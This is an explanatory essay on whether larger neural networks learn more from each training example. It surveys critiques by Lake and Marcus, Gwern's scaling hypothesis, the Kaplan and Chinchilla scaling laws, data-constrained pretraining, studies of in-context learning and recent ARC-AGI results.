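# Do larger models learn more from each example? Model size and the criticism that deep learning needs too much data

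## The criticism and the answer from scale

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple connected units. As a network goes through examples, the strengths of its connections change until its outputs come close to what its designers want. Since 2012 deep learning has overtaken older methods at recognising images and speech, playing games and handling language. Critics object that it needs far too many examples. A child may learn to recognise pineapples after seeing only a few, while the standard image collections of the 2010s gave networks hundreds or thousands of pictures of each kind of object. One answer is that larger networks learn more from each example, so the need for data should shrink as networks grow.

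A network's parameters, or weights, are its adjustable numbers, and the model's size, N, is how many it has. A language model reads text in tokens, usually words or parts of words, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict each token in a large body of text from the ones before it. Loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. A learner is more sample efficient if it needs less data to reach a given level of performance. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) starts from a definition of intelligence as sample efficiency and questions whether AI has become much better at learning from less data.

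### One character, two hours of Frostbite

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, by the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and two colleagues (2016), gives the fullest version of the complaint. It sets deep learning two challenges, the first of which is handwriting. A person who sees a single example of an unfamiliar character can recognise other people's versions of it, write new ones, break it into pen strokes and invent further characters in the same style. MNIST, the standard test of digit recognition, has 6,000 training images of each digit. The best networks came close to human accuracy on it, with an error rate of 0.2 per cent, but the paper criticised them for needing so many examples and for being able to do little else with what they had learned.

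Literate adults have already seen many letters. Lake and colleagues partly controlled for this by letting the competing programs study some alphabets before testing them on new characters, with one example of each. After five alphabets, about 150 characters, the best networks made errors 23 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for people. After thirty alphabets the gap had narrowed, but the networks still made errors two to three times as often as people. The team's own program, which represents a character as a short procedure for drawing it, matched human performance after studying only five alphabets.

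The second challenge was Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, dodges birds and bears, and has to get inside before time runs out. DeepMind had trained a network, the DQN, on 49 Atari games, and it reached human level or better on 29 of them, but not on Frostbite. Lake and colleagues compared the DQN's practice time with that of the professional player DeepMind had used for comparison. They also included a later, improved version of the network and two people from their own group.

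| Player | Practice at Frostbite | Score as a share of the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | none | about 1.5% |
| DQN | 924 hours | under 10% |
| Improved DQN | 2 hours | under 3.5% |
| Improved DQN | 116 hours | 19% |
| Improved DQN | 231 hours | 46% |
| Professional | about 2 hours | 100% |
| Tenenbaum (co-author) | up to 20 minutes | 155% |
| Ullman (co-author) | 15 minutes | 180% |

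The improved network eventually reached 83 per cent, and another variant reached 96. The last two rows deserve some caution because they come from an informal trial in which each man first watched about two minutes of expert play, and they compare single games with the professional's average over thirty. Ullman had scored less than half as much in a game five minutes earlier. But doubts about the two amateurs' results don't change the fact that the DQN had almost 500 times as much practice as the professional.

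Lake and colleagues attribute the difference to what people already know and how they learn. Infants have an intuitive physics: they expect objects to persist, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another. They also have an intuitive psychology, which lets them infer goals and beliefs from behaviour. Someone who watches an expert avoid the birds can infer that birds are dangerous without hitting one. People also build causal models, which are accounts of what produces the things they see. They form new concepts from familiar parts, an ability called compositionality, so they can understand a strange two-wheeled vehicle as a combination of wheels, a platform and handlebars. They also learn to learn, so earlier tasks help them learn later ones faster.

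One reviewer of a draft objected that the person and the network were not doing the same task, since the person has years of relevant experience and the network starts from nothing. The authors agreed, and replied that this was their point. If people learn quickly because they never start from scratch, we need to explain where a machine could get an equally rich start. They took no position on how much of that start is innate in people. They also expected future networks to look very different, with some ingredients built in and others learned from related tasks.

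Some researchers hoped that large enough data sets and enough computing power would be sufficient. Lake and colleagues thought this hope worth exploring but perhaps unrealistic. Evolution found the brain by trying different structures over millions of years. Ordinary training only adjusts the weights inside a structure that researchers have already chosen, so it might never reach the same result, however much data it had.

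### Schmisters

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed the need for large amounts of data first among ten problems with the field, citing Lake's work in support. His own example is an invented word, *schmister*, which means a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. You can tell at once whether you or your best friend has a schmister, and you can work out that your parents probably no longer do. You needed one definition and perhaps one example. Marcus thinks people can do this because the mind can represent abstract relations between variables, much as algebra does, and he points to experiments in which seven-month-old infants learned an abstract, language-like rule in two minutes.

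Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for picking up an abstract idea from a definition in words, and that it performed best with anywhere from thousands to billions of examples. He granted that with infinite data and computing there might be little need for any other technique. Because real data is limited, a network has to generalise from the examples it has seen, and Marcus held that it does this well only when new cases fall between those examples.

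This charge is stronger than the charge of slowness, but also easier to overturn. Lake and colleagues had measured how many examples a network needs, whereas Marcus said that networks had no way to learn from a definition, which is an ordinary way of learning. Some of the networks he discussed turned pixels into labels or joystick movements, and nobody can explain a word to such a system. Others read text, so they could at least take a definition as input. But the text-reading networks he described were easily misled. When two researchers inserted distracting sentences into the passages of a question-answering test, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 per cent.

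### The blessings of scale

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with largely the same design as GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. It could take on new tasks from instructions and a few examples in its prompt. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020), treats this as an example of a general pattern it calls the "blessings of scale", in which defects that seem to call for clever new architectures fade as the network, its data and its computing power all grow. The strong form of the hypothesis is that, given an architecture that scales, researchers need only train ever larger networks, because sophisticated behaviour will turn out to be the easiest way to do well on all the data.

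Gwern explains why predicting text could lead to sophisticated abilities by tracing how a model's loss falls as it learns, with rough figures in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. A model that has learned how common each letter and space is gets to about 5, and one that can spell gets to 3 or 4. Learning which words often appear together brings the loss below 3, and at around 2 the sentences start to make sense. People reach about 0.7. The late gains are tiny. For example, always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. A model learns logic, cause and effect, and other people's intentions only in this last stretch, once the easier improvements have run out. Pre-training must therefore use a great deal of text, since most of it teaches the easy things over again.

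The proposed explanation is that a very large network contains a huge number of sub-models, each a different partial way of fitting the data. Many of them fit accidents of the training examples, but their errors tend to cancel when the network combines them, and the combined result tends towards simple solutions. However, sub-models that memorise pieces of the data or rely on superficial features are the quickest to learn and the easiest to represent, which Gwern sums up as "neural nets are lazy". If there is little data or the problem is easy, memorising gives a low loss and training ends there.

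Large and varied data change which sub-model wins. In the case of addition, a network can probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general procedure for adding would occupy, so at first a table of answers is more compact. But the table grows with every new sum and the procedure does not, so somewhere in an internet's worth of text, arithmetic becomes the simplest way to predict the sums correctly. Gwern then applies the same reasoning to tasks. When the text contains a great many slightly different tasks, storing a separate solution for each one also takes too much space, and a general method for picking up the task at hand wins. That would be learning to learn, one of Lake's missing ingredients, without anyone having built it in. On this account, GPT-2 was too small or had not trained for long enough to learn this way.

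This appealing explanation was a conjecture in 2020. Gwern called the underlying questions "heavily debated" and offered the sub-models as a suggestion. The explanation also conflates two ideas about data. A footnote in the essay claims directly that sample efficiency rises with model size, based on measurements that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published that year. The main argument is that a network learns new tasks quickly after training on a very large and varied dataset, so the data is needed earlier, though not necessarily in smaller amounts.

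Gwern also had doubts about pre-training. The argument for it had always felt like a magic trick, because many algorithms can solve any problem in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe to do it. The subtle lessons might be so faint in ordinary writing that a model would need more text than exists to learn them. Models might be far too small to learn anything beyond the surface features of text. Abstraction might require a different architecture, in which case the current ones would level off at a poor standard. Or a model might keep memorizing facts and phrases indefinitely and never learn to reason.

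The reply is that the approach has since worked, and had only needed more computing and data than anyone had been willing to risk. This answers the worry about architecture quite well. It is a weaker answer to Lake and Marcus, because the method still needs far more data.

### The challenges since

Atari gives the clearest test of size by itself, because the learner has no pre-training. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that played each of 26 games for about two hours, as much as the professional had, and its average over the middle half of all runs was above human level. That kind of average can hide failures at particular games, but in 2016 a network was barely better than random at Frostbite after two hours. The new program used a much larger network than the DQN's, and it needed the extra size. But the paper also reports that "scaling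 network size is not sufficient on its own". An earlier program stopped improving at one to two times the standard width, while the new one kept improving up to about four times. Part of the difference came from regularisation, a set of methods that stop a network from merely memorising its data. Schwarzer and colleagues shrank the weights during training and periodically reset some of them.

One of the original critics has partly changed position on characters and words. In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) argue that networks did badly with few examples partly because nobody had trained them to do well with few. They review a remedy called metalearning, in which a network works through many short episodes, each with a handful of labelled examples followed by a test. The labels change from episode to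 episode so that memorising them is useless. Networks trained this way learn new handwritten characters from a few examples, often better than hand-designed learning methods do. Language models get similar practice by accident whenever a text introduces a new term and then uses it again, which is close to the schmister case. But the skill carries over poorly to problems unlike those in the practice episodes, and Irie and Lake note that language models still train on trillions of words, while a child needs millions.

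Gwern's later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), repeats that larger models reduce their loss more per data point, but it lists the gap in data between networks and people among the things nobody has explained. Patel thinks that making current models bigger cannot close the gap. Whether the answer from scale succeeds therefore depends on whether a larger model gains more from each training token, whether a trained model can learn something new from a few examples, and whether either of these brings its need for data near a person's.

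## What a larger model gains from each training token

Gwern's claim that sample efficiency rises with model size rests on *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). They trained language models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text, and the larger models reached any given loss after fewer tokens. They summed up the results in a scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments that predicts loss from size and data:

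L(N, D) = [(Nc / N)^(αN/αD) + Dc / D]^αD

Their fit gives αN = 0.076, αD = 0.103, Nc = 6.4 × 10^13 and Dc = 1.8 × 10^13. The first term in the brackets shrinks as the model grows, and the second as the data grows. A larger model can therefore reach the same loss with a larger second term, which means with less data.

A model with 100 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens of text has a size term of about 19,200 and a data term of 1,800, which together give a loss of 2.79. (Losses in this section are in nats per token, and a nat is about 1.44 bits.) A model with 1 billion parameters has a size term of only 3,500, so it can reach the same loss with a data term of 17,500, which corresponds to about 1 billion tokens. The larger model therefore needs a tenth of the data, but another tenfold increase in size reduces the data needed by very little.

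| Parameters | Tokens needed for a loss of 2.79 |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 billion |
| 1 billion | 1.03 billion |
| 10 billion | 0.88 billion |
| Unlimited | 0.86 billion |

The last two rows go beyond the experiments, which stopped at 1.5 billion parameters. The first saving also depends heavily on the starting point. By the same formula, a 100-million-parameter model can never get below a loss of 2.76, so it was close to its limit and gaining little from its last few billion tokens. If the starting point is a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens, even an infinitely large model would still need 3.4 billion tokens to reach the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues also report an almost hundredfold gain in sample efficiency, but that compares a very large model with the smallest possible one.

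### Why size helps with rare examples

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their formula, and called the effect of model size "especially mysterious". *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that in a small model, the weight changes that help with common tasks overwrite what the model learned from a rare example, so it has to start again at the next one. A large model keeps some of what it learned and builds on it.

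The explanation was first worked out for a toy network that learns 32 regression tasks at once, some common and some rare. The tasks share a fixed number of features. A feature's value is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature improves predictions for that task, and the network does best by keeping the most valuable features. To be equally valuable, a feature for a task that makes up 0.25 per cent of the examples has to improve predictions for its task 200 times as much as a feature for a task that makes up half of them. Narrow networks use their limited room for ever finer details of the common tasks. Wide networks soon learn the common tasks almost fully, and since little error is left to correct, training on them no longer changes the weights much.

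To isolate the effect of forgetting, the team withheld a rare task for as many as 1,280 training steps and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Small networks briefly picked up the task after each batch but lost it before the next. Larger networks kept more of it each time and gradually learned it.

The same thing happened in real language models. Huang and colleagues used OLMo, an openly available training system, to train models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in examples of two invented tasks, each written as two arbitrary tokens and an answer. One task was to compare the tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare, and they could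 also answer for pairs of tokens they had never seen. Grouping the examples into bunches separated by long gaps made learning worse, although the total number of examples was the same. The researchers also measured how much the weight changes caused by ordinary text overlapped with the direction that mattered for the comparison task. In a 20-million-parameter model the overlap was erratic and averaged 0.10, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, while in the 1-billion-parameter model it was close to zero.

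Huang and colleagues distinguish this from sample efficiency in the usual sense, where a small model learns more slowly but can catch up by training on more text. They study the part of the loss that a small model would never remove, even with unlimited text, although it has the capacity to do each task. The evidence that more training would never help comes mainly from the toy network, where training for ten times as long made no difference. The OLMo runs show only that small models failed within 210 billion tokens. The failure also depends on the mixture of data, and the authors suggest that adding more examples of a task may be a more efficient way to teach it than building a larger model. Still, the mechanism explains how a large model could need fewer mentions of an uncommon word or fact.

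### Chinchilla and the cost of a token

Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their finding that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. They also saw that this could not continue indefinitely, because the data would grow too slowly to prevent overfitting, in which a model fits accidental patterns in its training text and does worse on new text. Their formulas contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens.

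Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind overturned the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of text changes the weights. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan's team had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, and a model halfway through a long schedule has a worse loss than one whose schedule ends at that point. This made training on smaller amounts of text look less effective than it was. Many of Kaplan's models were also small, with under 100 million parameters.

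To test the new advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took the same amount of computing as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test, scoring 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60 on a large set of exam questions.

This result is compatible with larger models learning more from each token. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so Gopher needs four times as much computation per token as Chinchilla. A larger model can therefore learn more from each token but perform worse than a smaller model trained with the same total computation, because it trains on fewer tokens. Critics of deep learning, however, object to the number of examples it needs, so the computation per example is irrelevant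 to their criticism.

### How much data unlimited size could save

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with a simpler formula than Kaplan's:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. Because the terms are added together, making the model larger can't shrink the data term, which limits how much data a larger model can save.

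The ceiling follows in a few steps from compute-optimal training, which is the split between size and data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. If the model is 1 per cent larger, it must read about 1 per cent fewer tokens to stay within the budget. This lowers the size term by about α per cent and raises the data term by about β per cent. At the best split the two changes cancel out, so the size term must be β/α times the data term. Now let the model grow without limit. The size term vanishes, and the data term can rise to (1 + β/α) times its old value before the loss is back where it started. Because the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the number of tokens needed falls by a factor of

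(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this ceiling is about 8.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the results of 240 of the training runs from a published chart. They found that the original formula fitted these results badly, mostly because of rounding and because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, lower the ceiling to 7.1. A fit to a different collection of web text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) also implies 7.1.

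With the Besiroglu exponents, the savings for models of finite size are as follows.

| Model size, relative to compute-optimal | Tokens needed for the same loss | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 times | 57% | 1.15 times |
| 10 times | 29% | 2.9 times |
| 100 times | 19% | 19 times |
| Unlimited | 14% | Unlimited |

Doubling the model's size is worthwhile when training text is scarce, since it reduces the tokens needed by over 40 per cent and takes 15 per cent more computing. Beyond that, further savings in tokens soon require much more computing.

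These figures come from extending the formula to very large models with very little data, where it is least reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the losses were unexpectedly high, and those runs had the fewest tokens per parameter. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) find that the formula makes its largest errors where size and data are most out of balance. They raise the sum of the size and data terms to a power, so that the benefit of one depends on the other, as it did in Kaplan's formula. This better formula still has a ceiling of the same form, but its exact value is quite uncertain. With their exponents, it is about 7.7 on one set of training runs and 2.7 on another.

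Gwern has a more basic objection to the kind of calculation behind Patel's doubts about larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues were looking for the best use of computing power. They used one architecture, mostly conventional settings and less than one full pass through their text. Gwern thinks their formula describes that way of training and doesn't limit others, and people who aim to save data have already found large improvements by repeating the text, regularising more strongly and combining several models.

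### Training when text is scarce

Developers have a practical reason to look for such improvements. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that text on the web grows by 3 per cent a year while the computing used for pre-training quadruples. Another estimate, made in 2024, was that training sets would match the size of the entire stock of public human-written text in 2026. Kim's team therefore asked how low the loss could go with 200 million training tokens and unlimited computing.

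With the usual settings, and the best number of passes through the text for each size, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger models were overfitting. The team countered this with stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks the weights during training. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and once the team had tuned it for each size, the loss fell steadily as the models grew.

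The team then tested ensembles, in which several models are trained separately on the same text and their predictions are averaged. An ensemble of three models, each with 300 million parameters, had a lower loss than the team predicted for a single model of unlimited size. One proposed reason is that a single model tends to learn only one of several useful features in the data, and models with different random starting points learn different ones.

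| Training method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Data saving over the standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, at its best size | 3.75 | none |
| Strong weight decay, 300 million parameters | 3.57 | about 1.6-fold |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29-fold |
| The same, with an unlimited ensemble | 3.17 | 5.17-fold |

A saving here is how many times as much text the standard method would need to reach the same loss. The figure of 1.6 is a rough interpolation from Kim's fitted curves, and the last two rows are extrapolations. The largest savings the team measured were 2.09-fold for a single 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3.75-fold for an ensemble of five.

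The fivefold saving breaks down into a factor of about 1.6 from regularisation, 1.5 from going beyond 300 million parameters and 2.3 from ensembles. The first two factors are hard to separate completely, because extra size helped little until the weight decay was right. The table also starts from models that were already very large for their data. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on this much data would have only 10 million parameters, so the first row already includes some of the benefit of size.

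This supports Gwern's objection, though it is less encouraging about the benefit of size itself. According to Besiroglu's version of the formula, making a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens larger could reduce the data it needs by at most another factor of 2. Kim and colleagues got a reduction of about 1.5 times from increasing size. The comparison is loose because they made many passes through the text and the formula assumes one, but it doesn't suggest that the formula underestimates the benefit of size. Their larger savings came from methods that the formula leaves out.

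Two later papers report similar results. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens. Stronger weight decay, tuned together with the other settings, cut the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42. A model more than five times as large, regularised just as carefully, reached only 3.35. The penalty for having little text also grew with model size, so a large model loses part of its advantage when text is scarce. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) used a set-up inspired by Slowrun, a competition in training with limited data. For an earlier method that kept weight decay the same at every scale, their fitted formula predicted that more computing would eventually raise the loss. Under their own rule, a model ten times as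 large needs about 2.5 times the weight decay. Combining this rule with ensembles lowered the loss from 3.35 to under 3.20 on 100 million tokens, and the loss kept falling as they added computing.

An ensemble could count as a larger model, since it has more parameters in total than any of its members, but Baron and colleagues note that adding members usually reduces overfitting, whereas a larger single model overfits sooner. Kim's team also showed that the finished model can be small. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model reached a loss of 3.36 and kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage. When the teacher was a single 300-million-parameter model, the student still did about as well as predicted for a single model of unlimited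 size, even though no step involved training a larger model.

All these experiments are small by current standards. Kim and colleagues repeated theirs with up to 1.6 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of what Chinchilla was trained on, and found more than fivefold savings at every amount they tried. Their fitted curves predict about the same saving with far more text, but nobody has shown it at the scale of a leading model.

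## Learning from a few examples in the prompt

Besides learning during pre-training, a language model can learn a new task from its prompt, the text that a user gives it, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. It is much closer than pre-training to the way Lake and Marcus described people learning, from one example or one definition.

Suppose a prompt contains three scrambled words, each followed by its correct spelling, and then a fourth scrambled word. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes these through its layers. Each layer updates a token's activations using information from the tokens before it, so the activations for the fourth word come to depend on the three worked examples. The model uses these activations to calculate which token is likely to come next. The prompt doesn't change the weights that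 control this calculation, so the model keeps nothing it learned from the examples once the prompt is gone.

*When Context Sticks* (2026) describes learning from examples in the prompt as two loops. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights over a broad range of tasks. In the inner loop, the trained model adapts its activations to the current task. The inner loop may need only a handful of examples, but it depends on the outer loop, which used an enormous number.

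### What GPT-3 gained from examples

OpenAI built GPT-3 partly to find out whether larger models learn better from examples in the prompt. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models of between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. They tested every model with an instruction alone, with one worked example, and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100. On most tasks the larger models gained more from the examples, though the pattern was uneven.

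| Test | 125 million parameters | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 4% → 7% | 42% → 58% | 64% → 71% |
| Questions from web searches (WebQs) | 2% → 5% | 8% → 34% | 14% → 42% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 43% → 22% | 73% → 81% | 76% → 86% |

Each cell gives the score without examples, then the score with them. On LAMBADA, the smallest model did worse with examples, possibly because it couldn't follow their fill-in-the-blank format. On TriviaQA, the 13-billion-parameter model gained the most of the three.

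These gains are hard to interpret as learning, because worked examples of other trivia questions can show the model what sort of answer to give but can't contain the answer to the next one. The scrambled words are a better test. In one puzzle, the researchers put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word. The largest model recovered the word 8 per cent of the time from an instruction alone, 45 per cent after one example and 67 per cent after a hundred. Puzzles like this are unlikely to be common in ordinary text, so the model probably learned something from the prompt. But no model could spell a reversed word forwards, even after a hundred examples. GPT-3 processes text as tokens that are often whole words, which makes any task about single letters harder.

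Accuracy at arithmetic depended heavily on model size. With examples in the prompt, the largest model got every two-digit addition right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got about half right. Memorised answers can't explain much of the largest model's success. It solved 80 per cent of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test, but the team found only 17 of those problems in the training text.

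Brown and colleagues also ran something close to Marcus's schmister test. For example, they told GPT-3 that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote one that began "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". The prompt already contained example sentences for other invented words, the first written by a person. All five of GPT-3's sentences were at least plausible. The trial was informal and unscored, and using a word in a sentence is easier than working out that your parents probably no longer have a schmister, but GPT-3 did learn each word from one definition.

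The paper lists "poor sample efficiency during pre-training" among GPT-3's limitations, because the model is trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime. It also leaves open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the prompt or recognises tasks it saw in pre-training. It suggests the answer may depend on the task, since using invented words looks like new learning, whereas the ability to translate must come from pre-training.

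### Recognising a task or learning it

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether models need correct labels in their examples. They gave models 16 examples of a task, such as deciding whether a piece of text is positive or negative, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. They used six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, prompted each in two ways and covered 26 datasets, although they ran GPT-3 on only six of these. Random labels usually lowered scores by no more than 5 points. In three of four further tests, models given only wrong labels kept at least 92 per cent of the benefit of having examples.

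Other parts of the examples mattered more. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and with ordinary prompting, replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16. Using more than eight examples barely helped, whereas in ordinary training more labelled data helps a great deal at first. This suggests that the examples mainly indicate the kind of text to expect and the allowed answers, and that the model can already distinguish praise from complaint.

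Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They assume that pre-training text is a mixture of hidden tasks and prove that a model with fixed weights can then identify the right task from a limited number of examples. In their framework, in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". This follows partly from their assumption, since the tasks the model has to identify were already in its pre-training text.

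The main evidence on the other side comes from labels that contradict what a model already knows. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped all the labels in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labelled negative and negative reviews positive. They scored the answers against the normal labels, so a model should keep its usual accuracy if it ignores the examples and score zero if it follows them perfectly. Small models' accuracy changed little. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's later models, fell from 90.3 per cent to 22.5, so it was mostly following the swapped labels.

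GPT-3's accuracy fell only to the level of guessing. That may explain why Min's team, whose largest model was GPT-3, saw so little effect from wrong labels. But Wei and colleagues class GPT-3 as a "small" model because it behaves like one, which makes their claim about size somewhat circular. OpenAI had also not published the size of text-davinci-002, and its training differed from GPT-3's.

Their cleaner evidence comes from PaLM, a Google model trained in three sizes on the same data. The team used the labels "foo" and "bar", which give no hint of the task. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did no better than chance, and the one with 540 billion did much better. In the model families where the team varied the number of examples, larger models also gained more from each added example. Versions of PaLM that Google had further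 trained to follow instructions were better at learning tasks labelled "foo" and "bar", but worse at following swapped labels.

Later findings are mixed. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that swapped labels usually lowered performance significantly in the openly available LLaMa and Falcon models too, if they could do the task to begin with. Adrian de Wynter, in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but found in a large set of experiments that models generalised only to a limited extent to unfamiliar tasks. According to the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), experiments in this area often contradict each other because their results depend heavily on the set-up.

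Models probably both recognize tasks they already know and learn new ones from the examples in the prompt. When a task is familiar, a model hardly needs the labels, so random ones do no harm. When the labels are meaningless or contradict what the model learned in training, it can follow them only by learning from the examples, and larger models do this better.

### Chollet's tests of learning efficiency

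Most of these experiments used tasks that were common on the web, so the models may have already learned them in training. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a way around this problem by defining intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much it has practiced. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can always increase it with more training.

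The ARC-AGI tests apply the idea. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The rule is different in every puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must discover the goal as well as the rules. The designers try to require only basic knowledge of the kind Lake and colleagues attribute to infants, such as the idea of an object.

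By November 2026, models had nearly solved the series. On the leaderboard kept by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 98.5 per cent on the first version, 95.8 on the second and 100 on the third. Models improved especially fast on the games.

| OpenAI model | Date of result (2026) | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | With the model's reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
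| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The May result comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The journalist Faisal (2026) reports the standard score for GPT-6.2 in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The number of actions matters more here than the score because it measures how much experience a player needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. When Astra kept its reasoning between actions, it used fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels than the median person who finished the level, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to win. It doesn't regard the result as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games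 have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

The test also differs from Chollet's definition in that it counts the moves a player makes in a new game, but not the practice beforehand. Even if the test games are kept secret so that a model can't memorise solutions, a developer can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles. The winning entry in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, which scored 24 per cent according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles.

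It is hard to tell how much of the progress came from size. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 scored 61, 84 and 93 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. They are presumably in ascending order of size, but they may also differ in their training. Making models larger had earlier done little to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1, and as of March 2026, models that answered without first reasoning at length still did poorly on that test. The improvement came largely from letting a model work on a problem for longer.

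Very small networks can also solve some of these puzzles. One of the prize-winning papers that ARC Prize lists for 2025 describes a network with about 7 million parameters that scored roughly 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. Another program, CompressARC, had no pre-training. It trained a new network on each puzzle and solved between 20 and 34 per cent. CompressARC learns by changing its weights, so this isn't in-context learning, but it shows that a network can solve some of these puzzles from almost no data. Both programs did badly on ARC-AGI-2, scoring 8 and 4 per cent respectively.

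### Sutton's objection and the problem of keeping what was learned

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that language models do not learn from experience. In his view, they learn to imitate what people have written, and they don't change in response to what happens while they are in use.

The usual reply is that models do some of this learning in context, and ARC-AGI-3 makes that reply more convincing than it was in 2025. To win, a model has to try something, see what happens and revise its idea of the rules. Astra kept notes in a compact notation of its own. In a separate trial where it could also run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze without having been shown how a person would play the game. It added rules for combat and moving guards as it met them, and checked its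 predictions against what it saw.

However, this learning lasts only as long as the model still has the text. In the standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored 37 points lower than when it also kept its reasoning. The Decoder attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8 per cent to the same problem, the loss of its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of keeping the reasoning and summarising older text. ARC Prize retains the standard set-up so that all models face the same conditions. Keeping the reasoning seems fairer for a comparison with people, since a person doesn't forget the reasoning behind each move, although a person also remembers the game the following week.

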